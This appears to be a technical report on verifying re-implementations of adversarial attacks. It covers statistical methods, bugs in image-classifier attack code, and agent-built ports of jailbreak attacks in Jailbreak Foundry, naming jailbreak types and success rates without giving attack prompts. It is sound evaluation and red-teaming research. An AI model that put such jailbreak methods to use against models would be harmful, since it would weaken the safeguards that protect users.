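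When a team checks many ports at once, some faithful ones are likely to fail. If the team tests 30 faithful ports for significant differences at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Equivalence tests can instead fail to confirm that a faithful port agrees with the original. If each test has 80% power, the chance that all 30 ports pass is about 0.1%, so one failure among many ports is weak evidence of a bug.

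### Why repeated replies are not independent cases

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a researcher who needs 1,700 cases might send 100 prompts 17 times each. These 1,700 replies are less informative than replies to 1,700 different prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Miller separates the two sources of variation. With $n$ prompts and $K$ replies to each, the variance of the score is

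$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt's long-run success rate, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single verdict around that rate. In Miller's example, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. With 100 prompts and 17 replies each, the standard error is 3.1 points. Treating all 1,700 replies as independent would give 1.2 points. Even with unlimited replies per prompt, the standard error would not fall below 2.9 points.

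That limit comes from the choice of prompts, and a port can run on the same prompts as the original. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, someone interested only in a specific set of questions can consider just the variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the gap between two faithful implementations would then have a standard error of 1.4 points, and 12 replies per prompt would be enough for a five-point margin. The result would apply only to those 100 prompts, and the port could still fail to match the original on a type of request missing from the set.

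Related prompts also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for one model was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for questions sharing a passage. Translations or paraphrases of one harmful request cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses it by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating uncertainty.

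Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation unless the lower temperature is itself of interest, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make results differ more between prompts. Suppose a model gives one-word answers to true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

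### Layers of variation

A safety score can vary at several levels, and collecting more data at one level does little for the others.

| Layer | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Some requests are harder than others | More prompts, or the same prompts for both implementations |
| Attack seeds | The attack's random choices | More attack seeds |
| Training seeds | A model's starting weights and the order of its training data | Retraining with more seeds |
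| Judge calls | Verdicts on the same reply | Judging each reply several times |

If a single random choice affects all 100 prompts run under one seed, the results are not 100 independent tests of the method. When a researcher trains a defence once and evaluates it on 100 prompts, the prompts test that trained defence well but provide only one test of the training method. Suppose retraining with a new seed typically shifts the attack's success rate by 8 points, and the choice of prompts adds a standard error of 5 points. The total is $\sqrt{8^2+5^2} = 9.4$ points. Using 10,000 prompts would reduce the total only to 8.0 points, whereas retraining the defence with ten seeds would cut the seed's contribution from 8 points to 2.5.

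If an attack makes new random choices for every prompt, and each prompt has its own random-number stream, 100 prompts give 100 separate samples of the attack's randomness, even under one main seed. But they still test only one trained copy of the target model.

An experiment can measure the layers separately. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares designs for agents in a simulated grid world, each design has 30 training seeds and every agent runs on the same maps. The analysis separates differences between seeds, differences between maps, cases where a particular seed does unusually well on a particular map, and changes when the same agent repeats the same map. With prompts in place of maps, the variance of a method's average score on a fixed set of prompts is

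$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{prompt}}}{S\,n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{S\,n\,R}$$

for $S$ training seeds, $n$ prompts and $R$ repeats. Only more training seeds reduce the first term.

### How many training seeds

Machine-learning experiments often use two or three training runs, which is rarely enough to show equivalence. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment by Knopov that compared two training methods with two runs each. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01. But given how much the runs varied, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. It would have needed about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

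The number of runs needed depends greatly on the task. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained from different seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 points on another. On the second task, even a five-point margin would require 27 runs per method.

A small pilot experiment can estimate this variation but often underestimates it. Knopov and Shvai tested the procedure on 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. They used five pilot runs per method to choose the size of the main experiment, aiming for 80% power, but achieved only 60–66%. Replacing the pilot's variance with a cautious upper estimate raised the power to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs. They advise at least five runs per method, even when the sample-size formula gives fewer.

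Rare failures are harder to plan for. If 5% of training runs go badly wrong, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include no failures. Researchers should look at the individual scores as well as the average, and report failed runs separately.

### Comparing the same cases

Running both implementations on the same prompts lets researchers compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose an original attack and its port give these results on 100 prompts:

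| | Port succeeds | Port fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original succeeds** | 45 | 11 |
| **Original fails** | 6 | 38 |

The original succeeds on 56% of the prompts and the port on 51%. *McNemar's test* uses only the 17 prompts on which they disagree. The original alone succeeds on 11 of these, and the port alone on 6. If neither implementation is stronger, each of the 17 is equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur 33% of the time. There is therefore little evidence that the port is weaker.

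The test has an exact form based on coin tosses and an approximate one for larger numbers of disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact form for fewer than 25 disagreements. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether changes to a model have made it worse. That version suits someone concerned only about bugs that weaken an attack.

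The same two scores can be strong or weak evidence of a difference, depending on how many cases the two classifiers disagree on. In an example from *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), two classifiers have accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 cases. If they disagree on 12 cases, split 11 to 1, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.006. If they disagree on 40, split 25 to 15, the p-value is about 0.15.

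McNemar's test looks for a difference, so a high p-value does not establish equivalence. For that, the researcher needs the paired standard error of the gap. With $b$ prompts on which only the original succeeds and $c$ on which only the port does, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{17 - 0.25} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

An unpaired analysis of the same scores would give 7.0 points. The 90% interval for the five-point gap runs from −2 to 12 points, so this port still fails a test with a five-point margin. But if the two implementations are truly equal and disagree on 17% of prompts, about 580 prompts would give 80% power, instead of 1,700, and about 170 would be enough if they disagree on only 5%.

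### Sharing random draws

Pairing helps because the two scores tend to rise and fall together. For any two scores $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The *covariance*, the last term, is positive when $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high or low on the same occasions. Shared prompts usually make it positive because some requests are harder for both implementations. Miller illustrates the benefit of pairing with two equally variable scores that have a correlation of 0.5. He says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half. His figure of 969 questions for detecting a three-point difference should therefore be about 727.

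Researchers can increase the covariance further by giving both implementations the same random draws, a technique called *common random numbers*. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between them is 90% lower than with independent runs. Achieving the same reduction with independent runs would take ten times as many.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) simulated an economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between runs with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version of the experiment, the paired analysis showed that the basic income reduced wealth inequality, while an analysis that treated the same runs as independent could not rule out zero effect.

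Sharing seeds doesn't reduce the variance of the gap between two programs' success rates if the programs use their draws in different orders. Suppose a researcher tests an attack on one borderline prompt with 50 seeds, and the attack succeeds when its draw exceeds 0.5. If the original and the port both use the first draw from each seed, they agree every time and the gap has no variance. If the port instead uses the first draw to shuffle a list and the second for the attack, the results can differ. With seed 42 in NumPy's older interface, the original draws 0.37454 and fails, while the port draws 0.95071 and succeeds. The two draws are unrelated, so their covariance is zero and the standard error of the gap is 10 percentage points, the same as with different seeds.

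The same thing happens in disease simulations. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, runs that share a seed usually have little covariance. It also reports that matching the draws to individual decisions cut the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten in some applications. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* adds that sharing a seed can increase the variance when the draws are not synchronized.

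Knopov and Shvai found no benefit from shared seeds in two comparisons of training methods. The correlations between runs that shared a seed were −0.23 and −0.44, although with ten pairs in each comparison these could be due to chance. A port in another library can use the same random draws as the original by reading them from a saved file, as described earlier. The researcher should compare the two implementations on several sets of draws, since a bug may affect only some of them.

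### Evidence beyond a matching total

Two attacks can reach similar totals in very different ways. If two unrelated attacks each have a 50% chance of success on each of 100 prompts, their totals will fall within five points of each other more than half the time. Errors can also cancel out. The original might succeed on 60 prompts and a port on only 48, but if the port's judge is lenient and counts 12 failures as successes, both totals will be 60. Applying one judge to both sets of saved replies would reveal the difference.

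Averages over several tests can hide differences in the same way. In the experiment with two runs per method, the average scores differed by only 0.006, but the second method scored 0.028 higher on one of the five test collections and 0.012 lower on another.

Agreement on individual cases is stronger evidence because an unrelated attack is unlikely to produce it by chance. Some agreement is expected anyway, since almost any attack will succeed on very easy prompts and fail on very hard ones. But even if only 20 of 100 prompts are uncertain, each with a 50% chance of success, an unrelated attack would match all 100 verdicts only about once in a million tries.

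*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two judges that Larsen compared agreed on 89.1% of replies, but kappa was only 0.62. Most replies were refusals, so two judges labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%.

The best benchmark for a port is how often two runs of the original agree with each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. Suppose two runs of the original with different seeds disagree on 17 of 100 prompts, while the port and the original disagree on 35, with 18 in one direction and 17 in the other. McNemar's test would find no significant difference, because it only detects an imbalance between the two directions, and here the totals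 differ by one. But the port disagrees with the original about twice as often as chance variation would explain, so it probably does something different.

Intermediate values are more informative than a verdict, which is a single yes or no. A *trace*, a record of each step of a run, can include the exact text sent to the model, the options the attack considered and the score it gave each one. If two programs produce the same 50 scores to six digits, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

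The first step at which two traces differ shows where to look for a bug. If the text sent to the model differs, the search algorithm did not cause the difference. If the text matches but the scores differ only in their last digits, rounding is a likely cause. One near-tie can make all the later steps differ, so a researcher can check those steps individually by loading the original's recorded state into the port before each one and comparing the results.

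## Re-implementations of attacks on image classifiers

Researchers attacked image classifiers, programs that label pictures, years before they jailbroke chatbots. Several have rewritten or corrected a published attack and got a very different score. These attacks use an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Each colour value in a digital image usually runs from 0 to 255, and a bound of 8/255 means that the attack may change each value by at most 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still labels correctly under attack.

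As with jailbreaks, a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly, but changes within the bound could fool it on 90 of them. If a weak attack fools it on only 30, its robust accuracy appears to be 70% when it is really 10%.

### The DEEPSEC critique

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. They rewrote many published methods to fit one interface. One was the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), a simple attack that calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel in that direction by the full allowed amount. They reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

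Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argued that this was far too low. In an unfinished draft, he describes how he tested his suspicion. He wanted to run the FGSM code from CleverHans, an established attack library, but CleverHans only worked with TensorFlow and DEEPSEC's model was in PyTorch. So he loaded the model's weights into a TensorFlow copy. Before attacking the copy, he checked that it gave the same prediction as the original, with the same confidence, on every image in the training and test sets.

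The CleverHans attack fooled the copy on 61% of images. Carlini saved the altered images and gave them to the original PyTorch model that DEEPSEC had tested. It also got 61% of them wrong, so the conversion could not have caused the gap. According to the draft, he could not explain what was wrong with DEEPSEC's FGSM code.

The finished critique reports a success rate of 66% for his own implementation of FGSM on the same model. It also reports that 16 runs of DEEPSEC's FGSM code had a mean success rate of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that mean, but 66% is almost five above it, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the two implementations.

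Carlini questioned three other attacks as well, on weaker evidence.

| Attack | DEEPSEC's success rate | Comparison | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | New implementation, run on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | The official implementation, in CleverHans |
| BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
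| PGD, a close relative of BIM | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The comparisons for BIM and PGD use other researchers' published results, which could differ for reasons other than the attack code. But an iterative attack with a bound as large as 0.3 should fool an undefended digit classifier almost every time, so the low success rates are still suspicious.

Carlini found the faults in DEEPSEC's version of one defence, *adversarial training*, by comparing its code and settings with the original paper. In this defence, a model learns from altered images that PGD generates during training. The original method trains only on altered images and needs a large model, which the paper trained for 83 passes through the data. DEEPSEC mixed in unaltered images, used a small model and stopped after 20 passes. It ranked this defence below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier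 results. Carlini says the three differences may have caused the wrong ranking, but he did not retrain the model to check.

Some of DEEPSEC's comparisons would have misled readers even with correct code. For one defended model, it reported a success rate of 39% for an attack called LLC and 16.3% for a stronger one called ILLC. It calculated the LLC rate from only the 134 images on which LLC had already fooled an undefended model, but the ILLC rate from all 1,000 images. LLC therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

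### The DEEPSEC authors' reply

Carlini raised a separate objection in a public GitHub thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). DEEPSEC created its altered images using an undefended model, then showed the same images to the defended ones. This tests whether a defence resists images made for another model, but a real attacker could make images specifically for the defended model.

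The owner of DEEPSEC's code repository replied that the paper stated this setting at the start of its second section. The owner added that the strength of an attack tailored to one defence depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove such an attack is the best possible. That last point is correct, but an evaluation that never targets the defence will usually overstate the defence's strength more than one that uses an imperfect tailored attack. Carlini asked for the limitation to appear wherever the paper drew general conclusions, because a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full knowledge of the model.

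The reply did not address the faults in FGSM or adversarial training. An August 2024 index entry for the repository, Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, lists 15 open issues and dates the last code change to 21 May 2019.

### An attack that exceeded its own bound

Unlike DEEPSEC's errors, which made attacks look too weak, a more recent error made an attack look too strong. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the *multi-resolution self-ensemble*, a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy, resized copies of the image. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, reported an attack that cut the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

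*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this result. Fort wrote his own version of the attack, which strictly tracked how far each image had moved from the original, and got inconsistent results. He then read the team's code and found the reason.

The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code correctly kept the change to 8/255, but each new round measured the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. If $x_0$ is the original image, $x_{k-1}$ the output of the previous round, $x'$ the new candidate and $\varepsilon$ the bound, the correct rule and the faulty one are

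$$x_k = x_0 + \mathrm{clip}(x' - x_0,\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon) \qquad x_k = x_{k-1} + \mathrm{clip}(x' - x_{k-1},\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon)$$

Here "clip" cuts off any change beyond $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Under the faulty rule, the total change can reach $n\varepsilon$ after $n$ rounds. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. A change of 128/255 or more, which is possible from 16 rounds, can turn any image into a plain grey square, so near-zero accuracy is little evidence of how well the defence works.

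Fort told the team in December 2024. Zhang checked the code and agreed with him by email on 10 December. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly that it was "an unfortunate mistake" and apologised. The team then corrected its report and thanked Fort. With the bound enforced, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* gives these figures:

| Image collection | Robust accuracy before the team's attack | First report | Corrected report |
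|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | Near zero | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | Near zero | 14% |

The corrected attack still removes most of the robustness that the defence appeared to have. Fort describes the remaining robustness as non-trivial and reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100. He measured it on a larger version of the defence, so it does not contradict the team's 14%. Fort co-proposed the defence, so he has a stake in the outcome. The team agreed with his account of the bug but has not confirmed his preliminary figure.

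### Finding a broken attack without a reference result

People found both errors by comparing results with another implementation or an earlier score. A new attack or defence may have neither. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore check the attack's own run for signs of trouble. They list six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and give an automatic test for each. The *loss* in the table is the number that the attack tries to reduce.

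| What goes wrong | What the test looks for |
|---|---|
| Part of the model blocks the gradient | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, across 100 tiny random changes to the image |
| The code discards a success | The last image fails, but an earlier one in the same run fooled the model |
| The attack stops too soon | The loss is still falling at the end |
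| The attack targets a simplified copy of the model | The image fools the copy but not the defended model |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no bound on the change |

For the attack that stops too soon, the test records the lowest loss $\hat{L}$ found up to each step and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ of $n$ steps:

$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

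Pintor and colleagues use the last 10 steps and flag the run if $D$ is at least 1%. An attack that is still improving at that rate may succeed if it runs for longer.

Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned its last image instead of its best one in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks. PGD could therefore discard a successful image it had found earlier. This fault matters most for ports, because a new port of PGD could have matched one of these libraries perfectly and reproduced the fault.

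The last test in the table removes the bound on the attack, which can then replace the image with one from another class, so robust accuracy should be 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on models that read ballots, applied this test with a bound of 255/255. One model still had 16% robust accuracy under an attack called MIM. The study concluded that the attack's loss function was hiding useful gradients, and went on to improve a different attack instead of reporting the model as partly robust.

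Impossible scores can reveal a fault to a reader who has only the paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a defence that cleans up an input before a model classifies it. On a dataset of spoken commands, Sabre's paper reported 83.57% accuracy with no attack and 95.68% under a 20-step PGD attack, although an attack should not make a model more accurate. The paper also reported about 93% accuracy with a bound of 0.5 on the change to each pixel, which is enough to turn any picture grey.

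The cause was one line of evaluation code that replaced the gradient of Sabre's clean-up step with a crude estimate. This technique is meant for steps that have no usable gradient, but Sabre's step had one. When Carlini removed the line, the original evaluation gave less than 5% accuracy on MNIST, and raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 lowered accuracy to 0%.

Sabre's developers accepted Carlini's result and changed the code, and he broke three further versions. In the last version, running the developers' own attack raised accuracy to 100%, but the Sabre paper had reported 93%. Carlini concluded that this version could not be the code used for the published experiments. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps reduced accuracy to 4%.

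The six tests detect only known faults, so a run that passes all of them may still have missed a stronger attack, as Pintor and colleagues point out.

### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured how much the choice of library matters. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code, on the same models and images. They kept the default settings in nearly all cases and limited each implementation to 2,000 passes through the model per image.

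They score each attack by its *optimality*. For a given model, they plot robust accuracy against the size of the bound. A strong attack brings the curve down quickly and leaves a small area under it. If $A$ is that area for one attack, $A^*$ the area when the best result from any attack counts for each image, and $B$ the area if no attack ever succeeded, then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{B - A}{B - A^*}$$

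An attack scores 100% if it always finds the smallest known change and 0% if it never succeeds within the range.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change across all pixels, the original code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. ART scored lower because, by default, it restarts the search from five random points, while the original code uses one. The number of passes was limited, and ART used them up before it could look for smaller changes. Without the limit on passes, the extra restarts might have helped.

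The success rate alone would not have shown this gap. When the attacks could make changes of any size, the original succeeded on 100% of images and ART's version on 98.8%.

A port can also outperform the original. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, APGD in the library AdvLib scored 97% with the kind of bound described at the start of this section, while the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses a different loss function by default, which probably explains most of the gap, though they don't report a run with the loss functions swapped. AdvLib's version is better for testing a defence, but it doesn't closely reproduce the original. If a paper says only "we used APGD", readers can't tell which of the two attacks was run.

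Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors in several libraries. One attack crashes unless every starting point fools the model, and two others try to read beyond the end of an array. Crashes like these are easier to notice than an unsuitable default, which lets the experiment finish with a normal-looking score.

### Code that no longer runs

Researchers can compare a port with the original only while the original still works. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit for *certified robustness*. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a given bound can alter a model's answer.

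VeriGauge needed TensorFlow 1, which does not run on Python 3.8 or later, so they installed Python 3.7. One required package contained a Python 2-style command, which they corrected by hand. The toolkit then could not use their modern graphics card, an RTX 4090, so they found an older computer with a GTX 1080, the model used in the original VeriGauge work. There the program ran out of memory. After they added 64 GB of disk space as a substitute for memory, it requested 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB. They eventually got 16 of the tests to run.

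Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracies on unaltered MNIST images with the published values. Two matched to within 0.05 points, but one was 78% instead of 83.27%, and another was 28% instead of 35.87%. They treat these gaps as a sign of poor reproducibility. But all five of their figures are whole percentages, as they would be if each run used 100 images. With that few images, the standard errors for the two lower accuracies would be about 3.7 and 4.8 points, so gaps of 5.3 and 7.9 points would not be surprising.

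The paper recommends containers (packages that hold a program together with the software it needs), archives of old software versions, and fuller instructions. A container would have preserved Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1, but it still relies on the host computer's graphics card and driver, which caused some of the worst trouble here. The problem has grown since 2024, because Python 3.7 and TensorFlow 1 get no further updates while cards and drivers keep changing. The paper's list of package versions that more or less worked is probably its most useful part for the next person who tries.

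### Checks for a port

Someone porting an attack should verify the model before verifying the attack. If the port uses a converted model, the two copies should give the same predictions and confidences on every test image, as in the DEEPSEC critique, apart from tiny rounding differences. For gradient-based attacks, the gradients must match too. One revision of Sabre contained a rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, which comparing predictions would not reveal. If the original model still runs, it also helps to test the port's successful adversarial images on it.

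The next check is the bound. It should use the final saved images and compare them with fresh copies from the dataset, because the attack's own record of the "original" image may be wrong. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, in its corrected version, recommends doing this in a separate script. For images on a scale from 0 to 1, the check is short:

```python
original = load_test_images()
attacked = load_saved_images()

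change = (attacked - original).abs().max()
assert change <= 8/255 + 1e-6
assert attacked.min() >= 0 and attacked.max() <= 1
```

This would have caught the self-ensemble error after the second round. The same script should recompute the success rate from the saved images.

A port can also make the bound too tight. Many classifiers first rescale an image by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, often about 0.25. If a port applies the 8/255 limit after that step, the limit on the original pixels is only about 2/255, and the attack is much weaker. The assertion above would still pass, so the porter should also check that the largest change is close to 8/255, since a strong attack normally uses most of what the bound allows.

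Finally, the port should run on cases with a known answer. A linear classifier is a good one, since its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The most that an attack can lower the score is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ are the weights, provided that no pixel reaches 0 or 1. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bound of 0.1, the limit is 0.35. If a positive score means the correct label, a correct port of FGSM will fool the classifier on an image that scores 0.30 but not on one that scores 0.40. Failure on the first image means the attack is too weak, and success on the second means it has exceeded the bound.

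Setting the bound to its extremes gives two more known answers. With a bound of zero, the attack should leave the image unchanged. In a report about Torchattacks listed by Ecosyste.ms, a user claims that its FGSM alters images even then, though the listing does not show whether anyone confirmed this. With no effective bound, an iterative attack such as PGD should succeed every time.

Between those extremes, an iterative attack should do at least as well with a larger bound as with a smaller one. FGSM can do worse with a larger bound because it always moves every pixel by the full amount and can overshoot an image that would have fooled the model. The DEEPSEC paper reported fewer successes on MNIST with a bound of 0.6 than with a bound of 0.2, and Carlini's draft attributes this to DEEPSEC's use of FGSM.

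## Re-implementations of jailbreak attacks on language models

A jailbreak is harder to check than an image attack, which has a numerical bound that a separate script can verify. Much of a jailbreak method lies in the wording of its templates, its retry rules and the helper models that rewrite requests, and papers often describe these only partly. *Jailbreak Foundry*, the collection of 30 ports mentioned earlier, gives the fullest account of how such attacks change when someone else reimplements them. Its team presented it in July 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

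### How Jailbreak Foundry builds and tests a port

Three AI agents build each port. The *planner* (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification that lists the attack's steps, templates, settings and defaults. The *coder* (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) turns the specification into a module for a shared framework, then tests and patches it until it runs. The *auditor* (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it, and returns a list of faults. Building a port took 28 minutes on average.

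The auditor accepts a module only if every required step, template and setting matches the specification. A missing retry loop or an undocumented change in behaviour is enough to block it. But the audit loop ends after a fixed number of audits, so a module can go on to testing without the auditor's approval.

For the 22 attacks with usable official code, the agents could read both the code and the paper. The auditor consults the original code only where the specification leaves something open, so if the planner misreads the paper, the coder and the auditor may both follow the mistake. One of the team's experiments suggests that this happens. When they replaced the planner with another model, Kimi-K2.5, the port of the GTA attack scored 46% instead of 100%, even though the auditor was the same and had the original code. With no planner, the port scored 94%.

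The team then runs a *matched-setting test*. They take one configuration from the paper's main results, preferring the newest GPT model, and copy its target, requests, attack settings and judge as closely as they can. The gap for each port is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{port}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{paper}}$$

This is weaker than the parity experiment defined earlier, because it compares a new run of the port with a published number instead of with a new run of the original. If a company has changed or replaced a hosted target model since the paper appeared, the gap also includes the effect of that change.

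### What the average gap hides

*Jailbreak Foundry* presents the mean gap across the 30 ports, +0.26 percentage points, as evidence of high fidelity. But a mean near zero shows only that the positive and negative gaps roughly cancel. The port of SATA-MLM scored 20 points above its paper and the port of ISA scored 16 below, so their gaps average +2 points although neither port came close to its published score.

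Ignoring the signs, the mean gap was 5.9 points. Eighteen ports came within 5 points of the paper, six missed by between 5 and 10, and six missed by more than 10. (These figures come from the scores, because the printed gaps are not all reliable. For an attack called TrojFill, the paper gives scores of 97.0% and 87.5%, a gap of −9.5, but prints −6.3. The published mean of +0.26 agrees with the scores.)

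Splitting the ports into groups shows what the overall mean conceals:

| Ports | Number | Mean gap | Mean gap ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | +0.3 | 5.9 |
| Written with the original code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Written from the paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| Paper reported 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 | 4.3 |
| Paper reported 76% or less | 8 | +6.5 | 10.5 |

Ports written with the original code tended to score higher than the papers reported, while ports written from the paper alone tended to score lower. Missing code may not fully explain this difference, because the two groups contain different attacks. Three of the papers, all in the paper-only group, also used human judges, whom the team replaced with GPT-4o.

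Half the attacks had published rates of at least 90%, so their ports could not exceed them by more than 10 points. GTA's published and ported scores are both 100%, but a quite different attack might also reach 100% on that model, so the gap of zero does not show that the port matches the original. The team acknowledges that a setting with scores this high can be uninformative.

### A repair step that works in one direction

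If a port scored more than 10 points below the result in its paper, the team gave it an extra repair pass. A longer-running agent, Claude Code, compared the module with the specification and any original code, patched it and ran the test again. The team kept the patched version if it scored at least as well as the first one. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports that the mean gap for the six ports repaired this way shrank from −16.2 points to −7.6. Without that improvement, the mean gap for all 30 ports would have been about −1.5 points.

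Ports that scored too high got no such review. The table lists the six that still missed by more than 10 points at the end.

| Attack | Broad type | Paper | Port | Gap | Repair pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Obfuscation | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | No |
| SATA-ELP | Obfuscation | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 | No |
| JailExpert | Several strategies | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 | No |
| ReNeLLM | Misleading context | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | No |
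| SCP | Misleading context | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | Yes |
| ISA | Rewording | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | Yes |

The repair rule can prompt a second search for errors when a bug weakens an attack, but not when a bug strengthens it, for example by adding a retry. It also reruns a faithful port that scores low by chance, but keeps a score that is high by chance. The +0.26 is therefore partly a product of this rule, which makes it a weaker measure of how accurately the agents ported the attacks.

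The team attributes SATA-MLM's higher score to stronger retries and a more consistent choice of which word to hide, which reduced invalid and refused replies. These changes may make the attack more useful for testing a defence. They also make it a different attack, so a researcher who compared the port's 88% on an undefended model with the original's score on a defended one could not attribute the difference to the defence.

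A stronger attack can be mistaken for a more faithful one, as the ReNeLLM results in *Jailbreak Foundry* show. The team built ReNeLLM five more times, each time with one agent replaced or removed from the system. These versions scored between 54% and 66%, and *Jailbreak Foundry* counts each as a decline from the full system's 72.4%. But the published rate was 58.9%, and all five came closer to it than the full system did. They were not necessarily better ports, since an error can also lower a score to the right number, but the experiment cannot establish that the full system was the most faithful.

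### Checks beyond the score

The team compared individual requests as well as overall success rates. For Past-Tense, an attack that rewords a request and retries up to 20 times, they ran the original and the port on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after 20 attempts. On one of the successes, the original needed one attempt and the port needed three. The matching retry limit is useful evidence about whether the port follows the original's steps, but the three matching outcomes are weak evidence. Two unrelated attacks with the same overall success rates as the original and the port (88.0% and 83.9%) would agree on all three requests about 43% of the time.

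For QueryAttack, which recasts a request in a formal query language, the team examined 50 generated prompts, and all had the intended structure. This check would catch a broken template but not poor word choices within a correct one.

They also audited four ports by hand against the original code, and all four passed. They gave each port up to two points on each of eight criteria, including control flow, templates, search budget and unsupported additions, and gave full marks for any criterion that did not apply.

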